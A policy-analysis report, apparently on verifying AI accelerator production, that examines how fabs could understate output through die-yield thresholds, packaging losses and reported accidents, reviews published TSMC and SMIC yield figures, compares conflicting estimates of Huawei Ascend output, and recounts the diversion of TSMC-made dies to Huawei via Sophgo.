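A fab can use the threshold to hide usable dies without making a false statement. Suppose it declares that 32 of the 80 dies on each wafer meet the standard for its top product, which needs all 25 cores. The other 48 count as rejects, but 23 of them have at least 20 working cores, and 18 of those have 24. If the fab quietly sends those 23 dies to be packaged, its declaration is still correct.

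A fab may also have an innocent reason to scrap partly working dies or leave them in a warehouse. CSIS reports that customers want few of Huawei's degraded chips, although Nvidia's sell well. A government building a secret data centre would have less reason to reject such dies, since a die with 24 working cores has 96% as many as a perfect one.

The agreement could remedy this by defining a usable die as one with at least 20 cores working at a stated frequency and voltage, whether or not the maker wants to sell it. On the illustrative wafer, the fab would then have to declare 55 dies instead of 32. A low threshold works well because very few dies fall just below it. But the parties would have to set a new threshold for each design, and a die that misses the frequency target may still run at a lower speed.

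The alternative is to count computing capacity. A die with 24 of its 25 cores working counts as 0.96 of a die, and one with 20 counts as 0.8. The illustrative wafer then holds the equivalent of about 54 perfect dies, close to the plain count of 55 because most of the partly working dies have lost only one core. Including these dies changes the count much more than weighting them does, so a capacity count must cover the rejects as well as the top-grade dies.

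Chip researchers have long used such measures. In *Exploiting Microarchitectural Redundancy For Defect Tolerance* (2003), Shivakumar, Keckler and colleagues proposed a "performance averaged yield" for processors. They multiply the probability of each partly working configuration by its speed relative to a perfect chip, then add the results. In their simulated processor, spare rows in the caches gave a yield of 85% by this measure. Allowing other faulty parts to be disabled raised it to 98%. They credit earlier work on memory chips, which scaled yield by the storage that still worked.

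Shivakumar and colleagues measured speed by running test programs, mostly from a standard benchmark set. Measured speed is a better guide to usefulness than the number of cores, but it depends on the programs used. Peak capacity is easier for an inspector to check. CSET calculates it for the 910B by multiplying the number of cores, the clock speed and the operations each core performs per cycle. By this measure, the 910B4 has about 70% of the original 910B1's capacity because it has fewer cores and a lower clock speed.

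Peak capacity also needs an agreed definition. Huawei advertised the 910B as 80 trillion operations per second faster than its predecessor, but CSET traces a quarter of that increase to Huawei counting a type of computing unit that it had left out of the first generation's figure. A state under a cap would have an incentive to change its method so that it counted less capacity.

Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia in H100-equivalents, which are a capacity count of this kind. They exclude memory and software, so Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real performance is probably lower than these figures. They also exclude the speed of connections between chips, so an A800 would count the same as an A100. This is tolerable for a production cap because inspectors can check cores and clock speeds on the chip itself, whereas real performance changes whenever the software improves.

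Counting by capacity would remove the fab's main benefit from calling a 24-core die a reject, but the fab would have to declare which cores work on every die and at what speed. The fab would still run the tests, so someone else would have to retest a sample of the dies it had scored as zero.

### Packaging losses

The operator can also understate output at the packaging stage. For a product with one die, *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips, calculates the overall yield by multiplying the yields of wafer production, dies, packaging and testing. According to the paper, this does not work for products with several dies, because their manufacturing is more complicated.

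An inspector can convert a count of good dies into a count of accelerators only if they know how the packaging firm selected the dies. Suppose each accelerator uses two dies, and a wafer has 80 dies, 40% of them good. If the firm pairs only dies that have passed testing, the wafer yields 16 accelerators. If it pairs dies at random without testing them first, both dies work in only 16% of the 40 pairs, which makes about six accelerators. Packaging losses reduce both numbers further.

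CSIS attributes its 75% survival rate for the 910C to unnamed industry sources and gives it as a rough value for early 2025. The rate could easily have improved since then. Later in 2025, Patel and colleagues assumed lower packaging yields for Ascend chips than those of TSMC and the large packaging companies ASE and Amkor, and called their yield estimates conservative.

The 75% figure may not apply to newer products. According to Epoch AI, the memory in the Ascend 950PR appears to sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM. The assembly process therefore probably differs from the 910C's. Epoch AI expects later models to gain much of their performance from larger dies or more dies per package. Larger packages have more joints that can fail, and each failure wastes more silicon.

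An operator can exploit an outdated packaging yield in the same way as an outdated die yield. Suppose it assembles 160,000 accelerators and declares that 75%, or 120,000, survived packaging. If the true rate was 85%, it has another 16,000 working accelerators. Even perfect packaging would give only a third more than the declared number, but an understated packaging yield multiplies any understatement of the die count. If a fab also hid every partly working die in the illustration, true output would be nearly twice the declared figure.

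A working accelerator falsely reported as a packaging failure is harder to catch by counting memory than dies diverted at wafer sort. Whoever diverts the dies must find undeclared memory before they can use them, and a 910C needs eight stacks. An accelerator reported as a packaging failure already has its eight stacks attached, and the records will show them as lost with the package, so the memory account would still balance.

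A package can also fail only in part. According to CSET, the 910B4 appears to use two memory stacks instead of the four in other 910B models. A 910B with a faulty stack might therefore still be usable as a lower-grade product, so an agreement would have to define a failed package as carefully as a failed die.

Failed packages are easier to audit than failed dies because there are fewer of them. Starting 10,000 wafers at a 40% die yield leaves 480,000 rejected dies. Packaging the good dies at a 75% yield leaves 40,000 failed packages, each containing two compute dies and eight memory stacks. An operator that declares those losses should be able to present the failed packages.

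## What is known about actual yields at TSMC and SMIC

The 40% die yield in many of the examples above comes from two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. Most public evidence on yield is of similar quality. TSMC announces defect densities for some processes when it chooses to. SMIC publishes nothing comparable for its 7 nm-class lines, so outsiders rely on leaks, analysts' assumptions and what engineers can infer from taking finished chips apart.

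### Defect densities from TSMC

*'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* (Cutress, 2020) reports that TSMC, at a 2019 symposium, put the defect density of its 7 nm process, N7, at 0.09 per cm² three quarters after volume production began. Cutress reads a density of 0.10 to 0.11 per cm² for the newer 5 nm process from a chart TSMC showed in August 2020. Under the Poisson model, a density of 0.09 per cm² gives a 55% yield for the Ascend 910C's 665 mm² die.

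These are the best figures available, because a named company gave a specific number for a specific process and its customers could compare it with their own wafers. They are still hard to apply to accelerators. Cutress says a density below 0.5 defects per cm² is usually good, but at 0.5 a 1 cm² phone processor would yield 61%, while the 910C's much larger die would yield less than 4%.

TSMC also chooses what to disclose. Its April 2025 chart compares the defect density of its 2 nm process, N2, with that of three predecessors, from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after. Tom's Hardware describes the curves but gives no densities, so readers can use its account to rank the processes but not to calculate a yield for any of them.

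Test results can mislead too. TSMC cites an average yield above 90% for N2, according to 3DTested's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year*, but that figure is for 256-megabit memory blocks, each roughly a hundredth of the area of a 910C die. Tom's Hardware reports a yield of more than 60% in N2 test runs but doesn't name the chip.

### Reported yields at SMIC

There are good reasons to expect lower yields at SMIC than at TSMC. Export controls keep SMIC from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which can print in one step what takes the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines about four. Each extra step is another chance to ruin a die. An article in American Affairs attributes SMIC's "low and inconsistent yields" to pushing its DUV machines beyond their intended capabilities. But TSMC did not use EUV for the original N7 either, so DUV alone doesn't explain a poor yield.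 SMIC also has trouble importing spare parts, and its switch to Chinese-made tools is making its lines less stable, according to TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025).

Sources dispute how much lower the yields are. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) relays a 20% yield for the 910C from Reuters' sources in November 2024, and adds that the older 910B reportedly had a 50% yield. That same month, an unnamed person told Fortune that SMIC's 7 nm lines had poor yield and reliability, but gave no number (*China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI product*, 2024).

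In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips was close to 40%, up from 20% about a year earlier, according to the passage quoted in Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C chip reportedly achieves yield rates equal to NVIDIA H100*. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) and Tsai and Li give the same figure, but this repetition doesn't make it better supported. CSIS's own sources gave 20% for the 910B's die at about the same time.

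Financial analysts assume a yield to forecast revenue. Vijay Rakesh of the bank Mizuho estimated about 30% for SMIC in a 2025 note on Nvidia, quoted in Saleem's *Mizuho*. Morgan Stanley assumed 30% for the 910B in 2025, rising to 70% by 2027, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, which is based on a snippet of the bank's report on social media. Neither article explains how the analysts arrived at their figures.

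The table adds two figures from late 2025 and one from 2026. N+2 and N+3 are SMIC's names for successive versions of its 7 nm-class process.

| Yield | Product or process | Die area | Date | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Ascend 910B | 665 mm² | November 2024 | Press report, source not given |
| 20% | Ascend 910C | Two of 665 mm² | November 2024 | Reuters, unnamed sources |
| Close to 40% | Huawei's latest AI chips | 665 mm² if the 910C | February 2025 | Financial Times, two unnamed people |
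| 20% | Ascend 910B die | 665 mm² | Early 2025 | CSIS, unnamed sources |
| About 30% | SMIC, in a note on the Ascend 910 series | Not given | 2025 | Mizuho estimate |
| 30%, then 70% by 2027 | Ascend 910B | 665 mm² | 2025 | Morgan Stanley forecast |
| About 20% | Cambricon's largest dies, N+2 | Not given | December 2025 | Bloomberg |
| About 20% | N+3 and the planned N+4 | Not given | December 2025 | TrendForce estimate |
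| 70% | Kirin 9020 phone processor, N+2 | 137 mm² | 2026 | Epoch AI assumption |

Less reliable figures also circulate for a 5 nm process at SMIC. One social media tipster claimed a yield of 60% to 70% and another called that figure a rumour, according to Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm yields between 60 and 70 percent, claims tipster*. A press report reposted on the SemiWiki forum, *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, gave an expected yield of about 30%.

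SMIC's accounts don't show whether its 7 nm-class yields are low. Its gross margin fell from 22.0% to 19.2% in the last quarter of 2025. TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) reports that SMIC mainly blamed depreciation, while the Chinese outlet Sina blamed low yields on the 7 nm-class lines. Either explanation could be right, because the margin covers everything SMIC makes, including large volumes of older chips.

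### Whether the figures measure the same thing

The Financial Times defined yield as the percentage of functional chips made on the production line. That leaves open whether a chip is a die or a finished accelerator, and whether "functional" includes dies with a few bad cores. As the previous section showed, whether those dies are counted could by itself account for most of the gap between 20% and 40%.

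Packaging could also explain part of the difference between reported yields. Suppose the 910B's die yielded 50%, as reported in 2024. If the packaging firm joined only dies that had passed testing, and 75% of the assemblies survived packaging, 37.5% of the dies would end up in working 910Cs, which is close to 40%. If it joined untested dies, both would work in a quarter of the pairs, and the same packaging losses would reduce that to 19%. The same wafers could then lead to reports of 50%, 40% and 20%. This calculation is hypothetical, and few firms would risk scarce memory on untested dies. It also conflicts with CSIS, whose sources gave 20% for the die itself.

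Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC compute dies in a 910C, so some of the silicon did not come from SMIC. If the sources counted working 910Cs at the end of the packaging line, their figure partly reflects TSMC's wafers.

Huawei's targets are easier to understand if they include partly working dies. Tsai and Li report that the company wants to reach 60%. Reaching that with fully working dies the size of the 910C would require a defect density of 0.077, and Morgan Stanley's 70% would require 0.054. Both are below the 0.09 that TSMC announced for N7. TSMC has probably improved on that since 2019, so these densities may be possible, but SMIC could reach the same percentages much sooner by accepting dies with bad cores. In the previous section's example, 69% of dies had at least 20 working cores at a density of 0.138.

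The main problem with the Cambricon figure is the missing die area. A 20% yield implies 0.32 defects per cm² if the die measures 500 mm², but only 0.20 if it measures 800 mm². Tom's Hardware suggests that some of the failures may be dies too slow for their grade, which would lower both defect densities.

Die size may also explain why SemiAnalysis seems to have changed its mind about SMIC's yields. A heading in its earlier article, *China AI and Semiconductors Rise*, described N+2 as having "Good Yields", but in 2025 Patel and colleagues called SMIC's 7 nm-class yields poor, partly because Ascend dies are so large. Both descriptions could be fair, because at 0.14 defects per cm², a phone processor the size of the Kirin 9020 would yield 83% and the 910C's die would yield 39%.

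### What a finished chip reveals

For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut through a Kirin 9030, a phone processor of about 140 mm² made on N+3, and measured its transistors under an electron microscope. The fins, the thin ridges that carry current through each transistor, were about 9.5 times as tall as wide, compared with 7.8 times on a similar TSMC process. Fins that are too tall and narrow can be fragile and vary more from one to the next, which lowers yield. They worked from a handful of cuts and judged N+3 less mature than TSMC's process, but their public findings include no yield figure.

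Taking a chip apart can't directly give a yield figure, because a laboratory that buys a phone gets only a die that passed its tests. But the laboratory can reconstruct how the die was made. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* works out the complete set of photomasks for SMIC's N+3 process. An outsider can use this to estimate how many patterning steps could go wrong, but not how often they do.

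TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) used the firm's teardowns to predict in March that N+3 would have low yields on large AI dies and would not be viable for data centre chips. Huawei was already using N+3 to make the Ascend 950PR, which has smaller dies than the 910C. In May, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) described smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way to get reasonable yields. Mass production shows that Huawei thinks the yield is worth paying for, but a company with few other suppliers and strong state backing might accept a low one.

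Little new information about yield has appeared in the second half of 2026. A July teardown report, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026), is about density and power use. The newest yield figure is 70% for the Kirin 9020, which Epoch AI assumes in order to illustrate the effect of die size. Epoch AI calculates that, at the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would yield 12%, the 910C's die 18%, and the 950's die 35%, although the 950 uses N+3 and the Kirin 9020 uses N+2.

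### How yield changes over time

Every process in TSMC's 2025 chart has fewer defects as production grows, a pattern engineers call a learning curve. TSMC says high volume and many different products speed up the learning because they expose problems sooner.

If the Financial Times figures are right, SMIC's yield improved fairly slowly. A rise from 20% to 40% in a year means the share of failed dies fell from 80% to 60%, a relative decline of about 2.4% a month. In Leachman's data on older chips, that share fell by 4% to 6.5% a month. One possible reason is that SMIC's engineers wait longer for results. JP Morgan estimates that a wafer takes about eight months to become a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months on similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Measurements during production give earlier warnings, but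 engineers can change the first step and see the final test results at most once or twice a year.

Even at that slow pace, the 40% yield of February 2025 would have risen to 55% a year later and roughly 65% by the end of 2026. Outsiders don't know whether it did. Ten months after the Financial Times report, Bloomberg reported a 20% yield for Cambricon on the same N+2 process. The lower figure could mean that SMIC had stopped improving, that Cambricon's dies are larger, or that its design is harder to make. The published figures come from different chips, so they can't be combined into a learning curve for SMIC.

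Yield also varies from lot to lot. A lot is usually 25 wafers, which hold 2,000 of the 910C's dies. If each die independently had a 40% chance of working, nearly all lots would yield between 38% and 42%. Real lots vary more than that. None of the reports on SMIC gives this spread or specifies whether its yield figure is an average over a quarter or the result of a few good lots. An inspector would need the spread to recognise a suspiciously bad lot.

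### Sudden losses

On 19 January 2019, TSMC discovered that a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in patterning, had contaminated wafers at its Fab 14B in Taiwan. The supplier had treated a component abnormally, which created a foreign polymer in the coating. TSMC noticed the problem only when the wafers "deviated from normal yield" (TSMC, 2019). The company expected to lose about $550 million of revenue that quarter and to recover it in the next by making replacement wafers. Its 2019 annual report estimates the loss from the event at NT$3.4 billion, or about $110 million.

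The number of wafers affected is much less certain than the lost revenue. bit-tech's *TSMC warns of £426m hit from Fab 14B yield issue* reports that TSMC first said 10,000 were affected and later that it had scrapped more than planned, without giving a total. AnandTech's *TSMC's Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* notes that media reports ranged from 10,000 to 30,000 and that TSMC confirmed neither number. Even 30,000 wafers would mean more than $18,000 of lost revenue each, which seems high for a process that was then several years old, so the true number may have been larger. Outsiders were therefore unsure of the wafer count by a factor of three or more, even though the accident was well documented and TSMC is a listed company.

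A fab could hide wafers by falsely reporting an accident like this one. If it falsely reported 10,000 wafers as scrapped, the number in the opening example, it could hide enough good dies for 160,000 accelerators before packaging losses. Its books would show the same numbers of wafers started and scrapped whether or not the contamination was real.

Scrapped wafers may contain working dies even after a genuine accident. TSMC at first expected to salvage part of the affected production, then scrapped more wafers to protect the quality of what it delivered. A buyer who cared less about reliability might have accepted some of the scrapped wafers.

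The 2019 accident left evidence outside the fab. A supplier had sold the bad batch, customers were waiting for replacement wafers, and investors received a revised forecast. TSMC's annual report also lists a loss of NT$2.6 billion from a computer virus that disrupted its machines for three days in August 2018. An accident on a line where SMIC makes dies for Huawei might leave less independent evidence, especially if the supplier is Chinese too.

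### The range that the evidence supports

Reports and estimates for 2024 and 2025 put the yield of the 910C's die on N+2 at 20% to 50%, which corresponds to defect densities of 0.24 to 0.10 per cm² under the Poisson model. A 50% yield would put SMIC almost level with TSMC's N7 in 2019, which is hard to believe for fully working dies but plausible if the count includes dies with one or two defective cores. For the 950's smaller die, the same defect densities give yields of 38% to 66%. TrendForce's estimate of about 20% for N+3 would lower the bottom of that range if it applies to a die of that size.

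Inspectors can use even a range this wide to reject an absurd declaration. If SMIC declared a 5% yield for the 910C's die after years of production, they could reasonably ask why it was still making the chip. But any declaration between 20% and 50% would agree with at least one published source. On 10,000 wafers, a 20% yield gives 160,000 good dies and a 50% yield gives 400,000. A fab that achieved 50% could declare 20% and cite Reuters or CSIS. To check a declared output to within 5% at a yield of 40%, an inspector would have to know the yield to within two percentage points.

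## How far outside estimates of Huawei's output disagree

In June 2025 a US official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Three months later, Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000. Nobody who publishes such estimates has inspected SMIC's fabs or received a declaration of its wafer starts. The fourfold gap therefore shows how much uncertainty inspectors would face before counting wafers.

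The estimates may already have affected policy. In December 2025 the US government decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a press report that the government considered estimates of Ascend production capacity when making the decision.

### The published figures

The official was Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department, which administers US export controls. According to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, Kessler said that Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". Kessler gave an upper limit on capacity, but Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) shortened this to say that Huawei could make "just 200,000". In that statement, Kessler didn't say how the limit was estimated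 or whether it covers accelerators built from dies that TSMC had already made.

Other figures come from people who know Huawei's plans. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story from September 2025, reports a plan to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, about twice the number for 2025. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a figure of 200,000 910Bs for 2024.

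In December 2025, two American think tanks compared Chinese output with that of the US or Nvidia. CFR used a median and a high scenario for Huawei. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives all Chinese output as a percentage of US production, without a chip count.

| Source | Year | Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 200,000 | 910Bs | Earlier reports |
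| Patel and colleagues | 2024 | 507,000 | All Ascends shipped | Supply-chain data |
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | At or below 200,000 | Capacity, in "chips" | Government assessment |
| Gulf News | 2025 | About 300,000 | 910Cs | Unnamed insiders |
| Gulf News | 2025 | Up to 1 million | Dies, including old stock | Unnamed insiders |
| CFR | 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 | 910Cs | Two scenarios |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | All Ascends | Own estimate |
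| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | All Ascends | Supply-chain forecast |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 | 910Cs | Chinese memory supply |
| Gulf News | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Dies, including old stock | Unnamed insiders |
| CFR | 2026 | 1 million or 2 million | 910Cs and 950s | Two scenarios |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | All Ascends | Memory supply for each model |
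| IFP | 2026 | 1% to 2% | Chinese share of US output | Chinese die and memory capacity |

### Dies and accelerators

The 1.6 million dies in the Bloomberg story are easy to confuse with Epoch AI's 1.5 million accelerators, but Epoch AI's figure is about twice as large when both are converted to the same unit. Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 units of a newer chip with four, for a total of 700,000 accelerators. Epoch AI's 1.5 million accelerators have two compute dies each, or 3 million dies in total.

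It is also unclear which dies Bloomberg's sources counted. A news story reposted on SemiWiki identifies the four-die chip as the Ascend 950DT. Chips in the 950 series have only two compute dies each, but Epoch AI describes a purported photograph of the 950DT's sister model that shows what appear to be separate input/output dies beside them. If two of the four dies are input/output dies, the plan was for 1.4 million compute dies.

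Patel and colleagues expected 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs from SMIC in 2025, but their wording could mean either accelerators or dies. If they meant accelerators, the forecast requires nearly 2.5 million dies, whereas CFR reports it as 1.5 million dies. Patel and colleagues also thought that Huawei would make 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 if it had enough memory. That is less than 1.5 million, though packaging losses could explain the difference.

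CFR also appears to have used a SemiAnalysis forecast for the wrong year. It gives 200,000 to 300,000 as SemiAnalysis's estimate of finished chips in 2025, which resembles Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026. CFR then describes 800,000 as double the highest public estimate for 2025, although Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier.

### Old stock and new production

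An accelerator shipped in 2025 may contain dies made in 2024. Patel and colleagues' totals also include accelerators made with Huawei's old TSMC dies. They estimate that Huawei shipped 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 other accelerators in 2025. If the others were all 910Bs, the year's shipments contained about 1.46 million dies. The 507,000 units shipped in 2024 were mostly 910Bs, so they contained between 0.5 and 0.76 million dies. Finished products from the two years therefore contained 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. If a quarter of the assemblies failed in packaging, Huawei used 2.6 to 3.0 million dies to make them.

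TSMC's 2.9 million dies could therefore have supplied nearly all the Ascends that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. CFR also thinks SMIC may have made few or none of the 910-series dies, because Huawei's roadmap gives the Ascend 950 less processing power than the 910C.

Kessler's limit of 200,000 could be correct even though Huawei shipped 800,000 units, if it refers only to accelerators with new Chinese dies. Patel and colleagues don't read it that way and call it "significantly off the mark". They forecast that SMIC would make far more dies than Huawei could use that year. Shipment figures can't be used to test that forecast because they leave out stored dies.

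Gulf News reports that Huawei's projections of 1 million and 1.6 million dies include inventory and the company's internal estimates of yield. An outsider can't calculate the number of wafers from them without knowing how many dies were in stock at the start of the year. Inspectors would also need to know that opening stock, because otherwise Huawei could later pass off new dies as old ones.

### Memory and the forecasts for 2026

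The 2026 forecasts of Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI differ fivefold, mostly because of memory, which both consider the limit on finished accelerators. Patel and colleagues counted only what Huawei could build with Chinese HBM, and forecast 250,000 to 300,000 units. Epoch AI estimates a similar 240,000 units with Chinese HBM, but adds 750,000 950PRs that probably don't use HBM, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

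The same distinction may explain why IFP puts Chinese output at 1% to 2% of US production in 2026, while Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at almost 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. IFP based its estimate on China's domestic capacity to make dies and HBM. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM.

### SMIC's capacity and Huawei's share of it

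A forecast based on wafers needs SMIC's capacity, the share of it that makes Ascend dies, and the yield. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month on its 7 nm-class and more advanced lines by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these estimates conservative and exclude Huawei's own fabs, whose combined production could exceed SMIC's by 2026, according to some of the reporting they cite.

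The share that goes to Ascend is less certain. Patel and colleagues thought it was fairly low in 2025 because phone processors, with their smaller dies, were a better use of the lines. In their baseline scenario, Ascend needs at most 20,000 wafers a month. The table shows how many 910Cs Huawei could finish in a year at different shares and yields, assuming 80 dies per wafer, a 75% packaging yield and enough memory.

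| Ascend wafers per month | Share of 45,000 | 20% die yield | 40% die yield | 50% die yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 10% | 320,000 | 650,000 | 810,000 |
| 11,250 | 25% | 810,000 | 1.6 million | 2.0 million |
| 20,000 | 44% | 1.4 million | 2.9 million | 3.6 million |

The highest result is 11 times the lowest. Yield accounts for a factor of 2.5 and the share of wafers that go to Ascend for a factor of 4.4. For this range of assumptions, an inspector would learn more from a verified count of Ascend wafer starts than from the yield, although outsiders argue mostly about yield. The wafer count is also easier to check.

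Forecasts that cover rapid growth are even more sensitive to these assumptions. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's output of Ascend dies would grow about 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026. Growth in total capacity from 45,000 to 60,000 wafers would explain a factor of only 1.33. The remaining factor of about two would have to come from Ascend getting a larger share of the wafers, a higher yield or smaller dies. Switching from the 910C's die to the 950's would supply most of it, since a wafer fits 143 of the 950's dies but only 80 of the 910C's.

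Sources also disagree about whether wafers are scarce. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 includes 1.07 million 950 series accelerators, which need 2.14 million compute dies. At the 38% to 66% yields suggested in the previous section, SMIC would need 1,900 to 3,300 wafers a month to make those dies, not counting packaging losses. Even at a 20% yield, it would need only 6,200 a month, about a tenth of the capacity that Patel and colleagues expected.

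Yet Liang and Li describe SMIC's limited 7 nm-class capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story from September, also reports that limited production capacity is keeping Huawei from meeting demand, though it doesn't specify which stage is limited. One explanation is that only a small part of the 60,000 wafers can run on N+3, the process the 950 uses. Other customers may also have taken most of the capacity, or the estimate may be too high. The difference matters for verification because a fab with plenty of spare capacity could make many extra dies without reducing its deliveries to anyone.

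### Checking a forecast against the ceiling

The ceiling from the section on yield, wafer starts multiplied by gross dies per wafer, is also useful for checking published claims. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC needs at most 20,000 wafers a month "to produce millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers hold 1.6 million of the 910C's dies, or 1.7 million with the best layout, so SMIC could not make 2 million a month from them even if every die worked.

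The sentence makes sense if "per month" should be "per year". At yields of 20% to 50%, 20,000 wafers a month would give between 3.8 and 9.6 million good dies a year. The rest of the article fits that reading. For example, Patel and colleagues write that SMIC could make more than a million dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. At 9% of 45,000 wafers a month and a 40% yield, making a million dies would take almost eight months.

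This check catches only large errors. Patel and colleagues also write that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited. Those would contain over 10 million dies, well below the ceiling of 57.6 million that fit on a year's wafers at 60,000 a month.

The ceiling of 45,000 wafers a month is also too high to rule out either the low or the high estimates for 2025. Huawei would need between 1,100 and 2,800 wafers a month to make 200,000 910Cs, depending on the yield. SMIC would need between 5,200 and 13,000 a month to make the 2.5 million dies implied by the higher reading of Patel and colleagues' forecast.

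### Estimates that share sources

Epoch AI notes that its median estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 closely matches the number Huawei expects to ship, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. The match is weaker support than it seems because half of Epoch AI's total is the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei reportedly plans to ship, a number that RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, attributes to two insiders. If Huawei's plan is too optimistic, both totals are probably too high.

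The plan also depends on timing. RTHK reported in March that mass production of the 950PR would begin in April and full shipments in the second half of the year. To ship all 750,000 between July and December, Huawei would have to average 125,000 a month. If full shipments started three months late at the same rate, 375,000 units would ship in 2027 instead, and the 2026 total would fall by a quarter even if the production rate did not change.

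Estimates of past output overlap in the same way. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts Huawei's total since early 2024 at about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Their sum is within 5% of the 1.31 million Ascends that Patel and colleagues give for 2024 and 2025 together, but ChinaTalk took its figures from Epoch AI rather than making its own count.

ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese-designed accelerators provide the computing capacity of about 904,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. The range reflects uncertainty about both the number of chips and how to convert them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk thinks nobody can give a tight range for China's total computing power, which also includes imported, smuggled and rented chips.

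Some of the disagreement remains after allowing for units and stock. In September 2025, Gulf News reported that Huawei would have about 300,000 910Cs that year, 200,000 for customers and 100,000 for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. In the same month, Patel and colleagues forecast 653,000. Both figures count finished 910Cs in 2025 and allow for old dies, but the second is more than twice the first.

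Revenue offers a rough check on these unit counts. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* gives $7.5 billion for 2025 and about $12 billion for 2026. If Huawei sold 800,000 accelerators in 2025, it earned an average of about $9,400 on each. If it sold 200,000, the average was $37,500. For 2026, 1.5 million units would average $8,000. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price, the high unit counts would look too high and the low one too low. But accelerators Huawei makes for its own cloud may bring in no chip revenue, and older or simpler models probably cost much less.

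Large orders may provide better evidence of Huawei's output. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, although deliveries may continue into 2027. Huawei has also raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing tight supplies of components. If DeepSeek does install the chips, counting them would give a minimum for Huawei's output of the 950DT, but the count would not include dies that Huawei had never packaged.

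## Recorded and studied cases of dies escaping the count

In the largest known diversion of AI dies, Huawei obtained between 2 and 3 million Ascend compute dies from TSMC's fabs after TSMC stopped supplying it in September 2020 because of US export controls. Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, had ordered the dies, and the diversion involved no false yield figure.

### How the dies reached Huawei

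TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, which passed the blueprints to TSMC. The Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2025) is more cautious. It cites two unnamed people who said that the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched one in the Ascend 910B. The dies reached Huawei in 2023 and 2024, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on China about a letter from the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar.

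TSMC's machines contain US technology, so US export controls apply to its fabs in Taiwan. These controls bar TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and from making certain advanced chips for any Chinese customer without a licence. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that the design was for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for any company based in China. If he is right, TSMC could have refused the order without knowing about Huawei.

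The diversion became known when TechInsights took apart a 910B and found a TSMC die inside. The Japan Times (2024) reports that TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its findings, and that TSMC notified the US Commerce Department in about early October 2024. TSMC then stopped all deliveries to Sophgo, according to Heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden administration adds 16 new companies to Entity List* reports that Sophgo denied ever having a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

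In January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), cites "a risk of diversion to Huawei" but does not state that Sophgo had diverted anything. According to CSIS, an unnamed Taiwanese official told the New York Times that the chips had ended up with Huawei.

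Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, but that the US had taken no public action against it. A week later SemiAnalysis wrote that TSMC "is being fined" that amount, which goes further than the Reuters report.

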